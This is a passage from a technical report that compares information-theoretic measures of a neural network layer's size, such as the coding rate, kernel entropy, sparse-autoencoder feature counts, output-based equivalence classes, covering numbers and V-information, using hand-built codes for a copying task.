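The centred ratio passes the rescaling check for the layer as a whole, but it fails the recoding check and has no adjustable tolerance.

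### The coding rate

The coding rate does have a tolerance. It estimates how many binary digits it takes to describe an activation vector to within a given error. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, take the formula from a 2007 paper by Ma and colleagues. For centred activations it is

R = Σ ½ log₂(1 + v/D),

summed over the eigenvalues v of the covariance matrix, where D is the squared error allowed per neuron. Yu and colleagues fix the squared error ε² for the whole vector instead, so for d neurons D = ε²/d.

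With D = s²/12, the rate is exactly n for both the one-neuron-per-bit code and the single-neuron code. In the first code, every eigenvalue is s²/4, so v/D = 3 and each neuron contributes ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. In the second, the activation takes 2^n evenly spaced values. The variance of m equally likely values spaced s apart is s²(m² − 1)/12, so v/D = m² − 1 and the rate is ½ log₂ m² = log₂ m, which is n bits for m = 2^n.

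The value s²/12 is the mean squared error from rounding to a grid of step s, if all positions within a step are equally likely. The same proof works for any code whose neurons are independent and take equally likely values a distance s apart, including the four-neuron code above.

The agreement doesn't hold for the other codes or for other tolerances. The table gives the rate in bits for n = 8. The last column uses a normalisation described below.

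| Code | D = s² | D = s²/12 | D = s²/1,200 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron-per-bit | 1.3 | 8 | 32.9 | 8 |
| Scrambled | 1.3 | 8 | 32.9 | 8 |
| Single-neuron | 6.2 | 8 | 11.3 | 1 |
| One-hot | 0.7 | 8.4 | 319.7 | 255.5 |
| Repeated (r = 4) | 4.0 | 14.8 | 40.9 | 14.8 |
| Unequal-scale | 21.9 | 34.6 | 60.9 | 4.1 |

The one-hot code's rate of 8.4 bits is close to the correct 8 bits only by coincidence. At D = s²/12, the rate is (2^n − 1) × ½ log₂(1 + 12/2^n), which approaches 8.7 bits as n grows, so it would be about 8.7 bits even for 20-bit strings.

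As D shrinks, the rate grows without limit. Once D is small enough, dividing it by four, which halves the allowed error, adds one bit for every direction in which the layer varies. This adds 8 bits for the one-neuron-per-bit code and 1 bit for the single-neuron code, so their curves meet at D = s²/12 and separate as D shrinks further.

The formula can't level off because it was built for Gaussian data. Each extra digit of precision reveals something new about a normally distributed activation, whereas one bit completely describes a neuron that is always 0 or s. But a normally distributed neuron can have the same variance as this one, s²/4, and the formula depends only on the variance, so it gives both neurons the same rate. Yu and colleagues note that one can derive the formula by packing small balls into the space that the activations span. Those balls also fill the empty space between 0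 and s, but the packing number counts only vectors that the layer produces.

A fixed D also fails the rescaling check. Yu and colleagues point out that their training objective grows with the scale of the features, and they normalise the features to prevent this. One of their options makes the average squared length of the vectors 1. Applying it to the centred activations removes the dependence on units, but the codes no longer agree. With ε² = 1/3, the one-neuron-per-bit code still gets 8 bits, but the single-neuron code gets 1 and the one-hot code 255.5.

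None of this is an objection to how Yu and colleagues use the rate. They train classifiers to maximise the rate of all features together minus the average rate within each class, which pushes classes into different directions. They describe the formula as suited to Gaussian or subspace-like distributions, which the corners of a cube are not.

### Kernel entropy and the Vendi score

Kernel entropy starts from the similarities between activation vectors. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of vectors. For 256 strings, this gives a 256 × 256 matrix. Dividing the matrix by the sum of its diagonal makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities p and compute their Shannon entropy. Other names for the result are matrix-based entropy and von Neumann entropy. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a more general form,

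S_α = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ p^α,

which becomes the Shannon entropy as α approaches 1.

The simplest kernel is the linear kernel, the dot product of two vectors. If the activations are centred, the non-zero eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are those of the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor. At α = 2, the exponential of the entropy is then the participation ratio. At α = 1, the one-neuron-per-bit code has eight probabilities of 1/8 and an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For n-bit strings, the entropy is log₂ n bits.

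*Combining Entropy and Matrix Nuclear Norm for Enhanced Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) computes this entropy from the covariance matrix and describes the value, with logarithms in base 2, as "interpretable in bits". For the identity map over 8-bit strings, the entropy is 3 bits, which is the information in a choice among eight equally important directions. But the layer distinguishes 256 strings, which takes 8 bits, so the entropy is 5 bits too low as a measure of the layer's information. With a linear kernel, the entropy of d neurons is at most log₂ d bits, so it cannot exceed 3 bits for any eight-neuron layer.

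A Gaussian kernel avoids this limit. It assigns the similarity exp(−x²/2w²) to two vectors a distance x apart, where the width w acts as a tolerance. In the one-neuron-per-bit code, squared distances add across neurons, so similarities multiply. The similarity matrix is therefore the Kronecker product of n 2×2 matrices, one per neuron. Each has 1 on its diagonal and c = exp(−s²/2w²) off it, and after division by 2 its eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. Entropies add under this product, so the total is n times the entropy of a coin flip with probability (1 + c)/2 of heads. For n = 8, the total is 5.7 bits at w = s and 7.9 bits at w = s/2.

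The same method works for the repeated and unequal-scale codes. In the one-hot code, all pairs are equally similar, which gives one large eigenvalue and 255 small ones. The single-neuron figures come from an approximation for long rows of evenly spaced points.

| Code | Linear, centred | Gaussian, w = 2s | w = s | w = s/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron-per-bit | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| Scrambled | 3.0 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
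| Repeated (r = 4) | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| One-hot | 8.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Unequal-scale | 1.1 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Single-neuron | 0.0 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

As w shrinks, all six codes approach 8 bits from below. This is because, as *Information Theory with Kernel Methods* (Bach, 2022) shows, kernel entropy equals Shannon entropy when different items have zero similarity, and a Gaussian kernel approaches this case as its width goes to zero. *VNE* (2023), which uses von Neumann entropy to train image models, adds that it is a lower bound on Shannon entropy. Von Neumann entropy therefore can't exceed n bits for a layer that gives each string one fixed vector, whereas the coding rate can.

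A fixed width w still fails the rescaling check, so we again have to scan w and look for a plateau above the jitter. In the previous section's example of seven working neurons and an eighth that varies only through jitter, the gap must be at least 14 times the jitter to reach the same accuracy, compared with 75 times for magnitude.

The Vendi score is the exponential of kernel entropy, which converts the entropy into an effective number of items. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022) to measure the diversity of datasets. It ranges from 1, when all items are identical, to the number of items, when they are completely dissimilar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). For the one-neuron-per-bit code, the score is 53 out of 256 at w = s and 238 at w = s/2. In its probability-weighted form, the score follows the entropy when some strings are more common than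 others. If each digit is 1 with probability 0.11, the score would approach 2^4.0 = 16 rather than 256.

Computing time limits how long the strings can be. The time to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of items, and each extra bit doubles that number, so the calculation takes eight times as long.

### Kernel entropy in language models

Recent studies of language models mostly use the linear kernel. Skean and colleagues computed the entropy of the activation vectors of all the tokens (words or word fragments) in a prompt, layer by layer and without centring. They found that the entropy dips in the middle layers of the Pythia models, which predict each token from the ones before it, and interpreted this as the model compressing its input and filtering out details. They also found that on 32 text-embedding tasks some middle layer nearly always outperformed the last one,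 by an average of 2% to 16%.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the dip to a single token, the marker at the start of the text. In the middle layers, its activation vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. The paper proves that the largest eigenvalue is at least that vector's squared length, so one very long vector pushes the entropy towards zero. In LLaMA3 8B the entropy falls to 0.02. Removing the contribution that makes the vector so long keeps the entropy between 0.4 and 0.5.

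We can reproduce this in the one-hot code. Without centring, its linear kernel entropy is exactly 8 bits. If we multiply the activation of the neuron for 00000000 by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, that string's activation vector becomes 1,000 times as long as the others and the entropy drops to 0.005 bits. The network still returns every string. A dip in this entropy is therefore not evidence that a layer has lost information, although Pythia's middle layers may well have lost some.

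In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy to choose a few layers of the large model whose activations are passed to the small one. In Qwen3-4B, the last layer has an entropy of 0.044 and layer 28 has 0.469. But the model predicts its next token from the last layer, so that layer must hold everything the prediction needs.

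Choosing three layers with high joint entropy increased the average number of accepted draft tokens by 1.6% to 2.2% over the usual fixed choice, and the set with the lowest entropy did worst. The small model reads the activations through a linear projection, so it makes sense that a measure of how evenly they fill different directions would be useful here. *EntropyPrune* (2026) also uses the measure for selection. It finds a layer where the entropy of image tokens drops sharply and removes tokens there to save computation.

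*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) goes further and treats higher entropy as a sign of "better information preservation". This does not hold in general, because the codes above all preserve the same 8 bits but have linear entropies ranging from 0 to 8.

Kernel entropy can also measure a model's outputs. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took prefixes of three to five tokens from training texts and compared the real continuations with ones that models generated. They subtracted the entropy of the prefixes from the joint entropy of prefixes and continuations, and took the exponential of the result. For the OLMo model, the training data scored 338.6. Continuations sampled directly from the model's probabilities scored 297.3, and those generated by always choosing the most likely token scored 218.9.

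The ranking is convincing because the same kernel applies to every row and all three model families show the same gap. The absolute numbers are less meaningful because they depend on α. The same OLMo training data scored 67.4 with α = 2 instead of 1.

### Effective features from sparse autoencoders

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features that a second network extracts from the layer. This second network is a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature. Bereska and colleagues add up each feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives shares p that sum to 1. The number of effective features is

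F = exp(−Σ p ln p).

F divided by the number of neurons is meant to measure superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

If the autoencoder finds one feature per digit in the one-neuron-per-bit code, each feature has a share of 1/8 and F is 8. The repeated code also gives 8, because four neurons that always take the same value form one direction. The one-hot code should give 256 and the single-neuron code 1. In the unequal-scale code, the shares are proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so F is 3.9. F therefore counts directions, much like the participation ratio, and it equals the number of bits when each direction represents one digit and all directions have the same scale.

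A real sparse autoencoder might not find these features. The method works on the assumption that each feature is rarely active, but each digit of a random string is 1 with probability 1/2. The training penalty on total activation can also favour merging digits. When two neurons are both at s, representing them as two features adds 2s to the penalty, while representing them as one feature that points diagonally between them adds only 1.41s, if the autoencoder can activate that feature at the right times.

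Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 small models that pass 20 features through five neurons. The values computed from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the models' weights. In another test, on networks with 64 hidden neurons, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept growing because the autoencoder split features into finer ones.

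The test closest to the identity map used transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Bereska and colleagues compressed the activations from 45 dimensions to progressively fewer, and F settled at 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting. Performance collapsed when they left fewer dimensions than that. This is good evidence that F can track the number of dimensions a task needs.

Reversal, like copying, has to preserve the whole input, which is 11.6 bits for five symbols from an alphabet of five. This is close to 12, but probably by coincidence, because the autoencoder processed the activation vector at each position separately, and each position only has to output one symbol, or 2.3 bits.

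Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in one 512-neuron layer of the language model Pythia-70M in the text of their paper, but 10,000 in a figure caption. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings rather than as an absolute count.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring bits. They train an autoencoder whose features are either 0 or 1, penalising both the features' entropy and the correlations between them. The sum of the features' entropies then estimates the entropy of the layer.

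The paper's check is nearly the same as the test in this report. It takes r perpendicular directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, flips a fair coin for each, and adds up the directions whose coins came up heads. The result is a rotated one-neuron-per-bit code with n = r. For r up to 512, the estimate closely matched r, but without the penalties it was clearly too high. The entropy formula printed in the paper has only the term for ones, which would give half a bit per coin, so the reported figures presumably also include the term for zeros.

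The method should also handle the repeated and unequal-scale codes, where each digit still has its own direction. It would fail on the single-neuron code because the autoencoder computes each feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations and checking whether it is negative, with no adjustable threshold. With only one neuron, whose activation is never negative, such a feature can separate 0 from the other 255 values but can't separate those values from one another.

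## Setting the tolerance at the network's output

The measures in the last three sections compare activations, so their tolerance is in units of activation, which can be rescaled arbitrarily. One could instead compare the decoder's outputs. Two activation vectors then count as the same if and only if the decoder gives the same output for both, regardless of the distance between them.

### Comparing outputs instead of activations

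*Not Even Long*, a research note that Weyl AI published in January 2026, defines a measure of this kind. Let G be the part of the network after the layer, ℓ a distance between outputs and τ a tolerance. Two activation vectors z and z′ are equivalent if ℓ(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ τ. Weyl AI groups the vectors that actually occur into classes of equivalent ones. The layer's "natural precision" is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, rounded up to a whole number of bits.

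For the identity map, G is the decoder, which returns the string x when given the activation vector for x. At τ = 0, two vectors are therefore equivalent only if they represent the same string. With n = 8 there are 256 classes, so each of the six codes has a size of 8 bits. This result does not depend on the number of neurons, their values or the distances between vectors, so it holds for any other code that can be decoded correctly.

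Rescaling z by a factor α has no effect either, because the rescaled decoder gives the same output for αz as the original gave for z. The same is true if each neuron has its own α.

The tolerance now has a natural unit, because the output digits 0 and 1 are always 1 apart, whatever the gap s in the hidden layer. Let ℓ be the largest difference between two runs in any one output digit, and suppose jitter moves each output by at most 0.01. Two runs of the same string then differ by at most 0.02, and runs of different strings differ by at least 0.98. Every τ from 0.02 up to 0.98 gives 8 bits for every code. The packing number also had a plateau at 8 bits, but the plateau's position and length depended on the code.

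This approach also settles the case of the neuron whose only activity is a rounding error of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The decoder has to multiply that error by about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ to turn it into a digit. If it does, the network uses the eighth digit and the layer gets 8 bits. If the outgoing weight is 1, the output hardly changes and the layer gets 7 bits.

The definition rounds the logarithm up, which hides failures. Any layer with 129 to 256 states gets 8 bits, although one with 129 states gets almost half of the strings wrong. The figures below therefore leave the logarithm unrounded. One of Weyl AI's examples is a set of weights that each equal −1, 0 or 1, which suggests counting the values of each entry separately. Adding up such counts for activations would again give 256 bits for the one-hot code, so the classes have to consist of whole activation vectors.

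Nobody can list all the activation vectors of a large layer, so Weyl AI proposes substitutes, which lose some of these advantages. One is the binned entropy of the activations, which fails the rescaling check. Another uses the decoder's derivatives to estimate how much a rounding error in the layer changes the output. This works for the one-neuron-per-bit code with its linear decoder, where an error of e in a neuron changes the output by e/s. But the decoder that extracts bits one by one from the single-neuron code consists of thresholds, and its derivative is zero at every activation that occurs. The estimated change in the output is therefore zero even when each activation is rounded down to an even multiple of s, which erases the last digit.

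For networks that output probabilities, Weyl AI suggests measuring the difference between outputs by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a copying network is 99% confident in each digit, the outputs for two strings that differ in d digits are 6.5d bits apart. At 60% confidence, they are only 0.12d bits apart. A tolerance of 1 bit therefore separates all strings in the first network but merges many in the second. Setting the scale by the network's confidence is easier to defend than setting it by hidden activations, because a change in confidence is a change in the output.

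### Equivalents in the research literature

Grouping inputs by identical output is a standard construction in mathematics. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to study how a network glues parts of its input space together.

The closest peer-reviewed equivalent I could name for the size in bits would be a theorem about data compression.

*Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) studies how many bits of X one must keep to predict as well as from X itself on every task that treats certain inputs alike. It proves that the minimum is H[M(X)], the entropy of a label M(X) for the group of equivalent inputs to which X belongs.

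If two inputs are equivalent when a function f gives the same output for both, the label M(X) is f(X). For the identity map, H[M(X)] = H[X] = n bits. Dubois and colleagues give the example of a sequence of fair coin flips and tasks that depend only on the number of heads. Eight flips have nine possible counts, and the entropy of the count is 2.5 bits, compared with 8 bits for the full sequence.

Communication engineers reached the same result using graph colouring. In *On Network Functional Compression*, Feizi and Médard (2010) study a receiver that needs only a function of what several sources send. They draw a graph with one point for each value of a source, and join two values if the receiver has to tell them apart. Joined values must get different colours, and the source sends only the colour. *Function Load Balancing over Networks* (2020) points out that for the identity function, every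 pair of values is joined. The 256 strings therefore need 256 colours, or 8 bits.

Feizi and Médard's version also covers networks in which some information bypasses the layer, as in a transformer's skip connections. In one of their examples, one source has a number x₁ from 0 to 3, another has a bit x₂, and the receiver needs to know only whether x₁ + x₂ is odd. The first source can send one bit instead of two. Similarly, if a copying network passes the last three digits around a hidden layer, the layer has to carry only the first five, and its size is 5 bits.

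A second example shows that measuring each source's size given the other can miss information the receiver needs. Suppose two sources always send the same bit, and the receiver needs that bit. Neither source has to distinguish anything if the other does, so each has a size of 0 bits, but if neither distinguishes anything, the receiver learns nothing. The same problem arises in a copying network that carries all n digits in both its hidden layer and a skip connection. Each path has size 0 given the other, although the network needs n bits from the two together.

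### When one wrong digit is allowed

So far, the tolerance has been too small for two different strings to count as the same. Suppose instead that two activation vectors are equivalent if their outputs differ in at most one digit. Like closeness between activation vectors, this relation isn't transitive. Two vectors can each be equivalent to a third but not to each other, so Weyl AI's definition has no classes to count.

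If we merge any two vectors connected by a chain of equivalent ones, all 2^n strings end up in one class and the size is 0 bits, because we can get from any string to any other by changing one digit at a time. By this rule, a network that copies a million digits needs to hold no information, even if it may get only one of them wrong.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where researchers group similar states so that an agent has fewer to learn about. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that similarity to within ε is not transitive, so it does not partition the states. Abel (2018), in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, explains that finding the fewest groups in which every two members are similar is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. Abel and coauthors therefore use transitive relations.

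For strings, the relation "the first n − 1 digits agree" is transitive. It gives n − 1 bits, but it permits an error only in the last digit. The relation "the outputs, read as numbers, round to the same value" is also transitive, but it brings back the bin edges, which can separate 01111111 from 10000000 although the two numbers are consecutive.

A covering number, here the smallest number of output strings that come within the tolerance of every string, avoids classes altogether. Weyl AI mentions covering numbers too, but for activations, where they depend on the code. For n = 7 and one wrong digit, the three rules give:

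| Rule for a group | Groups | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of one-digit changes connects its members | 1 | 0 |
| Every two members differ in at most one digit | 64 | 6 |
| Every member is within one digit of a single output | 16 | 4 |

The 4 bits are the correct size for this task because a layer with fewer than 16 states produces fewer than 16 outputs, too few to come within one digit of all 128 strings. *On Covering Codes and Upper Bounds for the Dimension of Simple Games* (2016) gives the general bound, 2^n/(n + 1), and notes that Hamming codes meet it. A network with 16 states can thus do the task by returning the nearest of the 16 strings in the Hamming code.

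The second rule allows only pairs, because no three strings can all differ from one another in exactly one digit. It corresponds to a version of Feizi and Médard's graph that joins two values only if their outputs are more than a distance D apart. The rule never merges strings along chains, but it is stricter than the task requires. The decoder gives one output per group, so each member only needs to be close to that output, not to the other members.

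For n = 8 the bound is 256/9, so the task needs at least 29 states. Using Hamming's 16 strings for the first seven digits and copying the eighth achieves this with 32 states, so the size is between 4.9 and 5 bits.

At n = 7, allowing two wrong digits reduces the size to 2.8 bits, and allowing three reduces it to 1 bit. The one-neuron-per-bit code had the same covering numbers when distance was measured between activations. Now all six codes have them, so the output covering number passes the recoding check at every tolerance.

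*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) also merges by similarity, but it considers how the network computes a layer rather than how it uses one. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions according to which neurons are on, and within each region it acts as a linear function plus a constant. The paper measures how much information the region gives about the correct class. When there are too many regions to estimate this, the method merges those whose linear functions differ by at most a fraction ε of their average size.

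This relation isn't transitive either. At ε = 0.3, multiplying by 1.3 is similar to both multiplying by 1 and multiplying by 1.6, but those two aren't similar to each other. On images of handwritten digits, changing ε from 0.3 to 0.5 changed the estimate by up to 0.3 bits. The regions also fail the recoding check when the "class" is the string itself. They give 8 bits for the one-neuron-per-bit code but only 0.04 bits for the single-neuron code, whose neuron is off for 00000000 and on for the other 255 strings.

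### Limiting the average error

A covering number limits the error on every string. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed, limits the average error instead. For long strings of fair bits, the smallest size per digit at which a fraction D of the digits comes out wrong is

R(D) = 1 − H(D), with H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

An error of 11% halves the size, because H(D) = 0.50. For eight digits, the formula gives 7.9 bits at an error of 0.1%, 7.4 bits at 1%, 4.0 bits at 11% and 0 at 50%, an error rate that guessing also achieves. The size falls smoothly from n as the error rises, without the collapse that chains cause.

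Eight digits are too few to reach these values. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, shows the same limitation for two digits and one stored bit. The lowest possible average error is 25%, achieved by keeping one digit and guessing the other. Long strings would need only 0.19 bits per digit for that error, instead of 0.5.

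With eight digits and 4 stored bits, keeping four digits and guessing the rest also gives an error of 25%. Using Hamming's 16 strings for the first seven digits and guessing the eighth is better. Seven in eight strings then have one wrong digit among the first seven, an average of 0.875 wrong digits, and the guess adds 0.5. The total is 1.375 wrong digits out of eight, or 17%, which is still well above the limit of 11%.

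*Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (Kostina and Verdú, 2011) approximates the extra size per digit by √(V/n) · Q⁻¹(ε). Here ε is the probability of exceeding the permitted error, Q⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's tail probability, and V measures how much the source's symbols vary in how hard they are to compress. Fair bits don't vary in this way, so V is zero and the extra size per digit shrinks faster than 1/√n.

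Dubois and colleagues measure the error in bits of prediction loss, which makes the trade-off linear. If a decoder may lose δ bits in predicting the string, the minimum size is n − δ bits. All these versions give n bits when no error is allowed. Otherwise, the size depends on how one counts errors, which depends on the task.

### Information the output doesn't use

The identity map can't show whether a measure counts the information in a layer or the information that the network uses, because the two amounts are equal. They differ if we keep the one-neuron-per-bit code with n = 8 but have the decoder return only the first k = 3 digits and ignore the other five neurons.

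All 256 activation vectors still occur, so the packing number on its plateau and the mutual information with the input both stay at 8 bits, but the output-based size is 3 bits. In Dubois and colleagues' terms, this is H[X] − H[X|M(X)] = 8 − 5, the information in the input minus the information the task doesn't need. The single-neuron code also gives 8 and 3 bits if its decoder stops after extracting three bits.

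The 8-bit figure is the better answer if we want to know what someone could recover from the layer, for instance by training a new decoder on it, and the 3-bit figure is better if we want to know how far we could shrink the layer without changing the network's behaviour. For images the two figures can differ greatly. Dubois and colleagues treated an image and its caption as equivalent, so their compressor had to keep only what the two have in common. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it needed less than a thousandth of the bits that JPEG uses, and classifiers using its output did no worse.

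If nothing bypasses the layer, G's output for an input's activation vector is the network's output for that input. At τ = 0 the number of classes therefore equals the number of different outputs, which is the same for every layer of the network. We could have found the n bits for the identity map without looking at the hidden layer. The measure passes the three checks because it depends only on the function, but this also means that it can't compare two layers of one network.

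The output-based size does not measure how many neurons the decoder depends on. Suppose the decoder returns 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The output-based size is 1 bit, yet changing any single neuron changes the output, so the decoder depends on all eight. The layer would need only 1 bit if earlier layers had already computed the parity. Feizi and Médard give a similar example, in which four sources each hold one bit and the receiver must compute their parity. Each source must send its whole bit, but a relay that receives two of them can combine them and pass on one bit instead of two.

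A network can also carry information that it has not learned to use. As a control, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* trained networks on randomly shuffled class labels. The data were points in a plane from seven classes, with a label entropy of 2.64 bits. In a network with three layers of 25 neurons, the regions still carried 2.43 bits about the true class, although the network's accuracy on true labels was 16%. The regions were so small that most held points of one class regardless of what the network had learned.

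### One threshold per digit

The output-based measure allows any decoder the network has, including one with hundreds of extra neurons. If we instead consider a simple decoder, in which each output digit is a single threshold on a weighted sum of the hidden activations, the hidden layer needs at least n neurons for the decoder to return all n-bit strings, however precise those neurons are.

The proof counts regions. With d hidden neurons, an activation vector is a point in d-dimensional space, and each output's threshold is a hyperplane that cuts this space in two. All points in one region between the hyperplanes give the same output string, so the number of regions limits the number of strings. (If a vector lies exactly on a hyperplane, we can move the threshold slightly without changing any output.)

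Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can make. The first n − 1 make at most R(n − 1, d). They also cut the last hyperplane, which is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

Starting from one region when there are no hyperplanes, this gives the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d). For n = 8:

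| Neurons (d) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output strings, at most | 9 | 37 | 93 | 163 | 219 | 247 | 255 | 256 |
| Bits | 3.2 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.99 | 8 |

Three neurons can produce at most 93 of the 256 strings. With n − 1 neurons the maximum is 2^n − 1, so they can never produce all 2^n strings.

This limit matters in practice for classifiers that assign several labels to one input. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) show that when such a classifier has fewer features than labels, exponentially many label combinations become impossible to predict, and they find examples in three widely used datasets. They propose an output layer that guarantees that every combination with up to k active labels can be predicted. Kruglyak's solution to the encoder problem achieves this for k = 1 with two hidden units,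 by placing the activation vectors on a circle.

On the single-neuron code, a threshold recovers the first digit perfectly and the others progressively worse. As h rises from 0 to 255s, digit i, counted from the most significant, forms 2^i runs of equal length that alternate between 0 and 1. The best threshold comes right after the first run. It is correct on that run and on all the runs of ones, which makes 1 + 2^(i−1) runs out of 2^i, an accuracy of

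1/2 + 2^(−i).

The decoder gets the first digit right 100% of the time, the second 75%, the third 62.5% and the eighth 50.4%. On average, it gets five of the eight digits right, compared with four for guessing.

The scrambled code has enough neurons, but one threshold per digit can't recover the whole string. In the n = 3 example from the second section, the second digit is 1 exactly when the middle neuron is off, so one threshold recovers it. The third digit is 1 when exactly one of the last two neurons is on, and the first is 1 when an odd number of the three are on. For either of these digits, a threshold gets at most six of the eight strings right.

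At n = 8, a single threshold can produce about 1.8 × 10¹³ of the 2^256 possible ways to label the 256 vectors with zeros and ones. The chance that a random permutation gives even one particular digit such a labelling is less than 1 in 10⁶².

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this dependence on the decoder into a measure in bits. They start with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer is allowed to use. Each predictor f takes an activation vector t, or nothing, and returns a probability for every possible string x. The family must let the observer ignore the activations. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best predictor in the family,

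H_V(X|T) = inf E[−log₂ f[t](x)],

where the infimum is over all f in V. With H_V(X) as the same quantity when the predictor receives nothing, the V-information is

I_V(T → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|T).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary mutual information, and all six codes get 8 bits. Suppose instead that V contains only linear readers, which predict each digit separately by passing a weighted sum of the activations through a sigmoid. For n = 8:

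| Code | Linear readers | All readers |
|---|---|---|
| One-neuron-per-bit | 8 | 8 |
| Repeated (r = 4) | 8 | 8 |
| Unequal-scale | 8 | 8 |
| One-hot | 8 | 8 |
| Single-neuron | 1.2 | 8 |
| Scrambled | about 0.2 | 8 |

In the single-neuron code, the first digit contributes 1 bit, the second contributes 0.14 bits, and the other six together contribute about 0.05 bits. The figure for the scrambled code is an average over permutations. In a random permutation, each digit is almost uncorrelated with each neuron, so a linear reader with eight weights gains about 8/(2 × 256) nats, or 0.02 bits, per digit. In the example with n = 3, the calculation is exact. The second digit contributes 1 bit. The other two are uncorrelated with every neuron, so the best weights for reading them are zero and they contribute nothing. The layer therefore has 1 bit of V-information, although it holds 3 bits of information.

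Rescaling makes no difference if the weights can be any size. But Xu and colleagues' guarantee for estimating V-information with linear predictors assumes a limit on the weights, which makes the scale matter again. If no weight can exceed 1, the one-neuron-per-bit code has 2.5 bits at s = 1 and 0.3 bits at s = 0.1.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as relative to the observer and uses a version for single examples, which can be negative when the predictor would do better without the input. This happens in the single-neuron code. For 01000000, the activation is a quarter of the way up the range, so the linear reader gives the second digit a 30% chance of being 1, compared with 50% without the activation. That digit therefore contributes −0.7 bits.

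### Whether scrambling should change the size

Every measure that depends only on the set of activation vectors, including the packing number, magnitude, the coding rate and kernel entropy, has the same value for the scrambled code and the one-neuron-per-bit code. V-information with linear readers is 0.2 bits for the scrambled code and 8 bits for the one-neuron-per-bit code.

Xu and colleagues use encryption to argue that a measure should register such a difference. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But someone who can't decrypt it learns nothing from it, so a measure that treats the two texts as equal is a poor guide to what that person can do. The layer after a hidden layer is similarly limited, since it can only take weighted sums and apply a simple function to each. If the network in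 our example had no room for a second one-hot layer, it couldn't use the scrambled code.

Scrambling also lets a single fault corrupt more of the output. If one neuron of the one-neuron-per-bit code fails, at most one output digit is wrong. If one neuron of the scrambled code flips, the decoder returns the string for a different vector, and that string differs from the correct one in four digits on average. If the task tolerates one wrong digit, a single-neuron fault is therefore acceptable in the first layer but usually not in the second.

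V-information can rise from one layer to the next, which a measure of size shouldn't do. The scrambled network has a one-hot layer on each side of the hidden layer. With linear readers, the V-information is 8 bits at the input, 8 in the first one-hot layer, 0.2 in the hidden layer, 8 in the second one-hot layer and 8 at the output. Xu and colleagues regard such a rise as an advantage, because it reflects the useful work that computation does. But everything in the second one-hot layer came through the hidden layer, which could not have supplied 8 bits if its size were only 0.2 bits.

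The result also depends on the choice of reader, which the layer doesn't determine. Adding 256 hidden neurons to the reader raises the result for the scrambled code from 0.2 bits to 8, and smaller additions give values in between. Letting the reader use the digits it has already recovered raises the result for the single-neuron code from 1.2 bits to 8, because the reader can then extract the bits one at a time, in order.

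The case for leaving scrambling out of the size of the state is stronger, because the counting argument applies whichever strings the vectors stand for. The difference between the two codes also has a size, but it belongs to the decoder. Specifying one permutation of 256 strings takes log₂(256!) ≈ 1,684 bits, and a network that uses the scrambled code has to store that information in its weights.

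## Running the test on trained networks

We know the activation vectors of the six codes in advance because we built them by hand. A trained network may use any of these codes, a mixture of them or something else, so the test has to work from recorded activations alone.

### The procedure

1. Choose n small enough to run every string. For n = 8 there are 256 strings and 32,640 pairs of activation vectors to compare. For n = 16 there are 2.1 billion pairs, which is still practical.
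2. Train the network until it copies all 2^n strings exactly, with no connection that bypasses the hidden layer.
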